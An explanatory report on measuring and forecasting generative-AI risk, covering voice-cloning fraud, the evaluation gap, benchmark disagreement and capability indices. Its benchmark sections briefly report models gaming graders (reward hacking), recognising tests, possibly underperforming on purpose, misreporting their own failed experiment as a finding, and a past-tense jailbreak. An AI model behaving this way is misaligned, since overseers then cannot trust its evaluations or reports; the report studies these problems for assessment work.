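# Measuring and forecasting safety risks from generative AI when capabilities change fast and benchmarks disagree

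## What a forecast of AI risk has to predict

Generative AI produces new content, such as text, computer code, images, sound or video. The term also covers agents, which act through such output, for instance by sending an email or running a command on a computer. Governments, companies and researchers try to judge how much harm these systems may do, and how soon. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* was an early attempt, made in October 2023. It covered only the key risks and looked no further than 2025, citing three difficulties that forecasters still face: rapid progress in the technology, no agreed way to measure and compare models' performance, and the breadth of the models' capabilities.

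### Capability, tendency, hazard and risk

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so which models qualify changes as newer ones appear.

A capability is something a model can do with good prompts and the right tools, whether or not it usually does it. Assessors test for capabilities mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred chemistry questions that a program marks right or wrong. The score depends on both the model and elicitation, which is the set of prompts, tools, software and amount of computation that testers use to draw out the model's best performance. A model that fails a problem when it must answer at once may solve it with a calculator and more computing time.

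Passing a test shows that a system has a capability, but failing shows only that these testers did not find it with the tools they used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, warns that because results depend on the prompts and examples used, it is difficult to prove that a system cannot do something dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds that evaluators have only a limited set of techniques for eliciting capabilities.

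A model's tendency, which Bengio and colleagues call its "propensity", is what it does in ordinary use. A model may be able to write a persuasive ransom demand and still refuse nearly every time someone asks for one. Training a model to refuse changes the tendency but can leave the capability in place. This difference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards more easily and the developer cannot recall the model.

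A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. Risk is narrower because it combines the probability of a harm with its severity, for specified people over a specified period. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the difference with a knife, since asking whether it is safe in general is different from asking whether it is safe on a playground. The UK government used the word more broadly, defining a risk as any situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts, which is closer to a hazard. The stricter definition is the useful one for forecasting because people can check afterwards whether losses from a named type of attack doubled by a named date, but not whether a model "posed a cyber risk".

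### From a model to a harm

Several steps lie between a capable model and an injured person. A simple sum keeps them apart. Over a given period,

expected harm = the sum, over all uses, of (number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success)

or, in symbols, H = Σᵤ Nᵤ × pᵤ × hᵤ. The index u runs over every use that could hurt someone, with one term for fake kidnapping calls, another for break-ins to hospital computers, and so on.

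The words "attempt" and "success" fit crimes best. For accidents, N is the number of times people rely on the model, p is the chance that it fails harmfully each time, and h is the damage from one failure. The sum is less suited to what Bengio and colleagues call systemic risks, such as the weakening of critical thinking in people who rely on AI. This harm builds up over many uses, so no single use counts as the harmful event.

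Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the sum:

| Part of the sum | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Which uses belong in it | Threat modelling (working out step by step how someone could do harm with a model); reports of incidents |
| Number of attempts | Usage records of AI companies; crime reports; surveys of adoption |
| Probability of success | Benchmarks; red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker; experiments with people who work with and without AI |
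| Harm per success | Records of losses; for events without precedent, simulations and comparison with past disasters |
| Change in any of these during the forecast period | Trend lines; expert forecasts |

The British officials' reasons for caution all apply to this calculation. Rapid progress means that N and p may change before the end of the forecast period, the time for which an assessment claims to hold. Without an agreed way to compare models, p is uncertain even for the present. The range of uses is also too broad for anyone to list completely, and the officials thought it almost certain that threats they had not anticipated would emerge. A short forecast period limits the problem of rapid progress, but the sum can still omit uses that nobody has listed.

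An estimate of H also needs a baseline, since people committed fraud and built weapons before generative AI. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. In the formula, this is H with the AI minus H without it. The difference depends on what the baseline includes. Bengio and colleagues include existing AI models, so each new release may add only a little risk to the one before, but the total can still become large over many releases.

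### A cloned voice on the telephone

Voice-cloning fraud shows that a better model changes some parts of the sum more than others. In a CNN report, *AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise*, Duffy (2026) describes how the fraud usually works. A fraudster takes a few seconds of someone's speech, often from social media, and clones the voice with AI. The same social media pages may also identify the person's relatives. The fraudster then calls a relative in the cloned voice, claiming to be in jail or kidnapped and to need money at once. A mother in California lost thousands of dollars this way in May 2026. She called her daughter only after paying, and her daughter answered right away from work.

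According to ConsumerAffairs' *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, generative AI makes impersonations more convincing and lets fraudsters reach more people with less effort. The first effect raises the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the second raises the number of attempts. The harm from each successful scam depends mainly on how much money the victim can access, which a more convincing impersonation does little to change.

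The probability of success depends on whether the relative picks up, believes the voice, fails to check the story and sends the money. A better voice model makes the relative more likely to believe the voice, but there may not be much left to gain. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. A perfect clone would raise that to 100%, so if nothing else changed, it would increase successful frauds by a quarter at most. But the 80% comes from a listening test. A live conversation is harder to fake than a recording, which leaves more room for improvement on real calls, though panic probably makes victims easier to fool than volunteers in a study.

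The other links depend on families and banks. Relatives who have agreed on a code word, or who hang up and call the number they already have, defeat a perfect voice clone as easily as a poor one. Victims can also recover some of the money. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports from the FBI's 2025 figures that the bureau's recovery team pursued $1.16 billion in attempted thefts and froze 58% of it. Most of the team's cases have historically been frauds against businesses, so the rate may well be different for scams that target grandparents, but it does not depend on the quality of the voice.

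Even the past harm from AI is uncertain. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, including a little over $5 million from distress calls with cloned voices. Its analysts counted a complaint as AI-related only if the victim said so, and a victim who believed the voice may never find out it was cloned. The bureau had not tracked AI separately before, so there is no earlier year for comparison. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) relays a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud in the same year, about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's figure for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that it multiplied both FBI figures by the same factor to correct for under-reporting. If so, the correction covers people who never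 complained but misses those who complained without noticing the AI.

Even an exact total would give only the product of the three factors. At $5,000 per successful call, losses of $5 million could come from 100,000 calls with a success rate of one in a hundred, or from 10,000 calls with a success rate of one in ten. A forecaster needs to know which, because a more persuasive model could raise losses far more if 99 in 100 calls now fail than if 9 in 10 do.

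The factors are also correlated, since fraudsters will place more calls when calls pay better. Multiplying separate best guesses then gives too low an answer. In an invented example, two futures are equally likely. One has 100,000 calls and a 1% success rate, and the other has 200,000 calls and a 2% success rate. Multiplying the average number of calls, 150,000, by the average rate, 1.5%, gives 2,250 successful frauds. But the two futures contain 1,000 and 4,000 successful frauds, an average of 2,500.

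### The evaluation gap

Benchmarks mainly measure the probability of success, and only under test conditions. As a result, pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

A model's tendency to make harmful errors can change without a matching change in its measured capability. When researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores resembled those of more reliable models. Tests of defensive tools can also mislead. Detectors of deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings of things people never said or did, perform about 50% worse on fakes from the real world than on the usual test sets. A bank that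 judged its protection against cloned voices by such a test could badly overrate it.

Some of the gap between test results and what happens after release comes from defects in the tests, such as questions that leaked into a model's training data. These defects also help explain why tests of the same model disagree. Better tests would close only part of the gap, because no test before release includes the actual users, who make odd requests and vary in skill, or the people and institutions that hinder attackers. Testers also can't anticipate everything users will try. For example, researchers got past some models' refusals just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

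Benchmarks mostly overstate how useful a model is, but they can understate how dangerous it is, so assessors cannot correct for the error by marking every score down by some percentage. Weak elicitation hides capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. A poor result after serious elicitation is still good evidence that a particular harm is some way off. For example, a model that cannot produce intelligible speech will not defraud anyone by telephone. A high score is much weaker evidence about future harm, because it does not measure the number of attempts or the harm per success.

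### Acting early or acting late

Forecasters can estimate those factors from real-world evidence, but it arrives late. Attempts and losses become visible only after people have used a model for some time. The FBI's first count of AI fraud, for example, covered a year that was already over. Legislation is even slower. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years.

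The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If a government acts early, on weak evidence, it may entrench measures that don't work or that cause harm themselves. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed in the meantime, and a sudden jump in capability could make it too late to act.

The dilemma is more severe for some risks than for others. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a harm of size L, and the danger is real with probability q. Acting now is better than never acting if q × L is greater than C. Waiting can be better still, but only if firmer evidence about q will arrive before the harm does and the measure will still work by then. Both conditions roughly hold for voice-cloning fraud, where losses come in many separate cases and a bank can tighten its rules next year. Both may fail for a biological attack with AI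 help, because attempts would be rare, one success could do enormous harm, and the first solid piece of data might be the attack itself. The value of q is also disputed for dangers like this. Bommasani and colleagues note that some experts place them decades away, while others think society-wide harm could come within months.

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote at the request of California's governor, argue that evidence of risk can include more than harm already observed. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon go off to know that it would do great damage. They would also accept historical comparisons, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, and they favour rules that generate more of it, such as systems for reporting adverse events. The principle is right, but the nuclear comparison makes forecasting harm from AI look easier than it is. Physicists can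 calculate the force of an explosion from a well-tested theory, but forecasters have no theory of that quality for calculating the number of victims from a benchmark score. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe current evaluation techniques as nascent and ad hoc.

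## Why benchmarks disagree about the same models

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were two of the strongest models open to the public. Which one looks better depends on who tested them and how. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that they match on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which statistically estimates a single score for each model from results on many benchmarks. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, when Epoch gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand.

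The order can change even within one benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games in unfamiliar settings. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, tests models on a standard setup and also with an adapter, software that fits the test to one developer's own system. thezvi reports the results for Astra, and thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, adds those for Fable:

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's adapter |
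|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Fable leads Astra by about 9 points on the standard setup but trails it by about 2 with the adapter. Extra spending does not explain Astra's better result with the adapter, since the adapted run cost $4,100 and the standard run cost $24,200.

None of these figures has to be wrong. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as a measurement in which the model is only one ingredient. Slightly simplified, the formula is

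Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score, θ is the model's underlying ability, the function h represents one version of one benchmark, p is the prompts and tools, r is the computing budget, j is the grader and ε is random error. Costa also attaches a date to every score, because the measuring instruments change. For instance, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on Epoch's index, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed it at 166 in October. The model was the same, so the extra two points presumably came from new test results or a revised calculation.

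### Different abilities under one name

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that many benchmarks fall short of this because nobody has defined what being capable means. Success is easy to define for a program that detects a rare disease, which should find the disease where it is present and avoid false alarms. Raw accuracy would be a bad measure, because a program that declared everyone healthy would nearly always be right. Success is much harder to define for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general understanding and reasoning. One of its questions may require factual recall, skill with language and several kinds of reasoning, so we can't tell from a higher score which of them improved.

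The label "economic value" covers benchmarks that measure different things. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks of digital work, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5 scores 78.6% on GDPval, according to Mercor, a company that runs its own AI leaderboards, but 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

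The benchmarks use different tasks and passing standards. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and a model passes a project only if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as a paid professional's. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis objects that GDPval prompts contain every detail the model needs, whereas finding the information is a large part of most jobs. Someone forecasting job losses could reach opposite conclusions from the two scores. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

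Safety scores have the same problem. GDPx, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, has a section on alignment, which is roughly how well a model's behaviour fits what people want from it. Astra scored 37.6% on that section and Fable 9.3%. Much of Astra's gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Yet thezvi calls Astra "pretty misaligned", mainly because it pursues what an automatic grader would reward and drifts from what the user wanted. A model can ask permission and protect data in some tasks and still pursue the grader's reward in others, so assessors who need to know whether an agent will exceed its instructions should check which tasks an alignment score is based on before using it.

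A tie on a broad index can also hide different strengths. When Lee broke down the index for the previous pair, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed on software engineering by 164 to 167. Epoch's work includes designing graphics and planning research, which differ from both mathematics and software engineering. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. Since benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, a model with weak judgement can do well on an index and badly at Epoch's work. This is the most likely explanation for Astra's 17-point deficit.

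### Prompts, tools and computing budget

Elicitation can change a score more than a new model does. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI was surprised by the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and tripled it by turning on two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other, compaction, condensed older material when a session grew long. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved any beyond the first. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the solved levels are still good evidence of capability.

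It is less clear which setup gives the fairer comparison. The software company MindStudio points out that an adapter may reflect real use if the products people buy also preserve reasoning between steps. A standard setup runs every model the same way, but it may suit some models better than others. For risk assessment, the higher figure is usually the relevant one, because a capable attacker will also look for the best setup.

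The software around an agent also affects its scores on everyday tasks. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 in a software environment called Pi but lost to it in Anthropic's Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, where Digital Applied (2026) reports scores of 50.2% to 55.4% for the same Claude model in three agent systems. The ShellBench researchers found that the choice of model generally mattered more than the environment, although the environment mattered more for stronger models.

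Even trivial changes to a prompt can affect which questions a model gets right. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,365 easy science questions and 32 versions of the prompt, which differed in wording, order of answer options and number of worked examples. The researchers measured how reliably a single version shows which questions are hard for a given model. On a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable, reliability was no higher than 0.65 for any model. Averaging over all 32 versions raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing. Most benchmark results come from a single version of the prompt, so some of the questions a model seems unable to answer were made hard by that version.

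Budget is the computation that testers allow, often measured in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. According to thezvi, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5.2 at 65 on its maximum effort setting and 62 on a lower one. At 62 it ties with Astra, so its lead depends on a setting that many users would find too expensive.

A model may fail a long task only because its token budget ran out. Tom Adamczewski built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must recreate a program without seeing its source code. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Adamczewski says that the hardest tasks ran to around 100,000 lines of code and that the best systems could not finish them with as many as a billion tokens, but his best guess was that they would with more.

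### Leaked questions and faulty answers

A model that met the test questions in training can score well without having the ability that the test measures. Developers can also train on material that closely resembles a public test, which has a similar effect. Mercor looked for this with new, unpublished tasks in the style of GDPval:

| Model | Public tasks | Unpublished tasks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
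| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |

Fable 5 ranks last of the five models on the public tasks and first on the new, unpublished ones. Every model scored lower on the new tasks, as expected if they are harder, but difficulty alone does not readily explain why one model lost 13 points and another 27. Leaks or heavy practice on GDPval-like material would explain the difference. The new tasks may instead draw on skills in which Fable 5 happens to be strong, and the table is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

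Faulty questions and answer keys also make scores inaccurate. If 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%, and a model that scores 98% has probably learned some of the mistakes. Such faults are common. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026 and graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed", while the other four provided too little information for a verdict. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis's quality checks flagged nearly half the tasks in a popular coding benchmark as broken. Unclear instructions lower scores too. When Mercor (2026) specified the tasks in its APEX-Agents benchmark more clearly, scores rose overall.

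### Graders

A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but someone has to judge a legal memo or a research paper, and people disagree about such work. Under30CEO, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that human experts agreed only 71% of the time on one set of tasks.

AI judges are cheaper but raise a further problem, because the judge may be one of the models being tested. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 papers. Only 21 passed its check for scientific integrity, of which it had written 11, another OpenAI model six, and Claude Opus 5.5 four. Human scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

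GPT-6 Astra's own evaluations are weak evidence that it wrote the best papers, though it may have. Hong found that models rank their own output above better human work. Costa cites research in which replacing the AI judge changed the scores for the same answers.

Models can also learn to satisfy a grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The startup Gray Swan tested for it in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a benchmark with similar loopholes, Gemini's score would be a much less reliable measure of its ability to do the task than Astra's.

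Hand grading, which Epoch uses, makes loopholes harder to exploit, but it also makes scores depend on the graders' standards. Epoch marks each piece of work against the requirements it would set for its employees, and a score of 100% means that it would be fine to hand the task over. In one task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style and still drew a cluttered chart. An organisation with different tastes might have been more lenient. Other errors would fail under any organisation's standards. For example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in a pilot experiment so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% means the task was failed, because a person still has to find and repair the mistakes.

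### Which results companies publish

Companies choose which comparisons to publish. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of Fable's cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Fable ran at its maximum effort setting and Astra at "xhigh". It also reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model had been used.

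If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, full marks on the missing nine would have raised its average by 9 × 50 / 122, or about 3.7 points, which is not enough to close the gap. Zero marks on all nine would have widened the gap by the same amount. The effort settings matter more for the cost claim, since Fable's maximum setting is also its most expensive.

MindStudio found that OpenAI's launch of the earlier GPT-6 Astra compared a 99.9% result, obtained with an adapter, with results from older models that had run under less favourable conditions. Readers can allow for such differences if the company discloses them, but they cannot correct for tests that it ran and left out. This is a reason to give more weight to testers who publish the same set of results for every model.

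### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. SWE-bench Verified, which has models repair faults in real software projects, is close to saturation. Digital Applied reports an independently confirmed score of 95% for Claude Fable 5. That leaves only five points to separate stronger models, so a few faulty tasks can decide their order. Testers who want to rank frontier models on programming have had to turn to other tests, such as SWE-bench Pro, on which Anthropic reported 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. The two benchmarks have similar names but are different tests, so the lower score on SWE-bench Pro does not mean that programming ability fell.

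ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter is also saturated. Astra scores 100% and Fable 97.7%, so there is little room for them to differ. But on the standard setup, both models still fail often enough for the test to separate them.

Benchmarks now saturate quickly, many within months. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, lasted unusually long. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, said on a podcast that it came out at the end of 2023 and was saturated in the winter of 2025. The test was expensive because experts reviewed each question and tried to answer questions from outside their fields. Burnham also argued that a saturated benchmark is still useful. This is right for risk assessment, because the benchmark shows that the leading models can all do its tasks, even though it no longer ranks them.

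Replacing saturated tasks helps show what models still can't do, but it also makes a test harder over time, so average scores can stay flat while models improve. Epoch, for example, removed a simple chart-making task from its hand-graded set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

### Best performance and reliable performance

A single score also doesn't show whether a model succeeds every time or only sometimes. Testers can check this by running each task several times and counting only the tasks the model gets right every time. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK.

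Two models can both score 97% on a single try but behave very differently. One might always answer the same 97% of the questions correctly and always miss the other 3%, so it would still score 97% if a question counted only when the model got it right five times in a row. The other might have an independent 3% chance of failing each time on every question, so its chance of getting a question right five times in a row would be 0.97⁵, or about 86%. Only users of the first model could learn which questions to avoid.

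Agents can be inconsistent on everyday tasks too. In ShellBench, the top-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks. The ranking can depend on whether testers count tasks solved in every run or tasks solved at least once. On Mercor's revised APEX-Agents, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of tasks in all four runs, more than any other model, but some comparable models solved more tasks at least once.

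The risk of accidents depends on how reliable a model is. A pharmacist who relies on a model to check doses needs it to be right every time, so one that succeeds 10% of the time would be useless. For misuse, one success may be enough. If an attempt to break into a computer succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An attacker who can retry easily and recognise success can therefore do a lot with an unreliable model.

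### When a difference is too small to rank models

Even with identical conditions and a perfect answer key, a test contains only some of the questions its designers could have written. Suppose model A answers 72% of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 75%. If each model had received its own random set of 500, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical size through chance alone, would be

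√(0.72 × 0.28 / 500 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the observed 3 points runs from roughly −2.5 to +8.5. A could be the better model, so the ranking is undecided. With separate sets of questions, it would take about 1,700 for each model before a 3-point gap was twice its standard error.

Testers can do better with the same 500 questions if both models answer all of them. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Suppose B alone is right on 30 questions and A alone on 15, while they agree on the other 455. The difference is still 15 questions, or 3 points, but its standard error is now

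√(30 + 15 − (30 − 15)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.013

The range is now about 0.3 to 5.7 points, which favours B. Pairing narrows the range because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 195 questions and the standard error would return to 2.8 points. Testers can make this calculation only if they keep the result for every question, which is a good reason to publish those results along with the averages.

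Results from small tests need the most caution. The October round of Epoch's hand-graded test had only 11 tasks. Suppose the November round was about as large, and the gap between Astra and Fable varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, a plausible assumption for work this varied. The average gap would then have a standard error of 30/√11, or about 9 points, and Fable's 17-point lead would be a little less than two standard errors. That is decent evidence that Fable does this kind of work better, but the size of its advantage is much less certain.

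Companies should treat rises and falls in benchmark scores alike. According to thezvi, Anthropic dismissed a fall from 68% to 64% on PhysicianBench, a medical test, as noise. That may well be correct, but then a four-point rise on the same test would also be noise.

### What a test of dangerous capabilities can establish

All these causes affect tests of dangerous capabilities, where a mistaken conclusion does more harm. A low score can rule out a danger only if the testers used strong prompts and tools, allowed a realistic budget and switched off safeguards that others might get around. Under30CEO reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity and biology, so those scores measure the filter together with the model. thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5.2 has looser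 safeguards than Fable 5.2, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, so a low score for Fable on a biology test might reveal little about what Mythos can do.

Repeated failures also do not prove that a model cannot do a task. If a model fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 tries about once in 20. At that rate, an attacker with 100 further tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that the tries are independent. Many dangerous projects do not allow 100 tries, so the calculation applies better to attacks on software than to growing a pathogen, where each failure takes weeks and uses up materials.

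A high score is stronger evidence about capability than a low one, as long as leaked answers or reward hacking did not produce it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and says this is the most the test can measure. The result sets a lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit. Both high and low scores are weaker evidence when a model can recognise a test, because it may behave differently elsewhere.

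Companies have often acted on risks that their tests failed to rule out. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a reasonable way to use weak evidence, but as models improve, easy tests stop being reassuring, and assessors have to rely on harder tests whose results are less clear.

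OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, yet according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored slightly lower than the previous model on biological tests at that level. Such a small drop is hard to interpret because it could come from chance, more frequent refusals or the model deliberately underperforming. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold. thezvi agrees but asks what result would have led to the opposite decision. Unless a company names that result before testing, outsiders cannot tell whether a higher score would have changed the decision.

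## Combining many tests into one measure of capability

To compare models that took different tests, a capability index estimates how hard each benchmark is together with how capable each model is. A plain average of benchmark scores would not settle disagreements between tests, because testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and a model that happened to take the easy ones would come out ahead. Because benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them, there may also be no single test that distinguishes among the models of 2023 and also among those of 2026.

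### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI, and Epoch AI uses their approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is

predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep when the tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can then do nearly all.

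Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and a new model is 0.5 units more capable than the old one. The harder benchmark's difficulty equals the old model's capability, and the score on it rises from 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points. The easier benchmark's difficulty is one unit lower, and the score on it rises from 88% to 95%, a gain of 7 points. The same improvement in capability therefore looks larger on the harder benchmark when measured in points. It looks larger on the easier one when measured by the relative drop in failures, which is 60% there and 46% on the harder one.

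When test results overlap, the formula can be used to estimate capability, slope and difficulty from scores. Suppose other tests have already placed model B half a unit above model A, and a new benchmark gives A 50% and B 73%. Only a slope of 2 and a difficulty equal to A's capability fit both scores. If model C then scores 88% on this benchmark, it must be one unit above A, even if A and C have no other test in common. A series of such comparisons can place models on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

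In practice a computer estimates all the unknown values at once, choosing those that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 unknown values from 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these would have been poorly linked to the rest.

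The test scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch has since changed the scale, so GPT-5 now scores 150 (Lewis 2026, *General capability*). Zero does not mean "no ability" on either scale, so a model at 150 is not 50% more capable than one at 100.

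The estimates are least certain at the ends of the scale. With a slope of 2, the best model would score 0.7% on a benchmark 2.5 units above its capability and 0.1% on one 3.5 units above. On a test of 50 questions, both scores would probably be zero, so nobody could tell how hard either benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Capability estimates also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158. If the margins for newer models are similar, GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that it was more capable.

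### How far benchmarks agree, and what one number omits

A single number is a reasonable summary only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which they mostly do. The formula of Ho and colleagues explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, which found that two dimensions explain most of the differences between models. One is roughly general capability, and Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's models.

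The exceptions follow the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

For safety, these exceptions can matter more than the average. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 40 benchmarks, including one on virology. If a model improves by one unit on only the virology benchmark, its index score rises by about 1/40 of a unit, which is too little to notice. But a biosecurity official needs to know the virology result. The benchmarks behind the index also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index is a poor guide to skills such as deceiving people, and it does not measure tendencies at all. Tests for specific dangers are worth repeating when the index rises, and a flat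 index does not justify skipping them.

### Whether the units are equal

Lewis makes a more basic objection, that nobody has shown that a point on a capability scale is the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, as a centimetre is the same length anywhere on a ruler. Without equal units, an index can still rank models, but it cannot show that one improvement was twice as large as another or that progress is speeding up.

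In the worked example, the steps from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% count as equal only because the curve is logistic. If scores rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, and both tests had the same slope, the first step would be more than three times the second. The two shapes fit the data about equally well. In a comparison that Lewis cites from Ho and colleagues' paper, the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation and a straight line with cut-off ends explained 86.8%. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve alone does not change the broad picture, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

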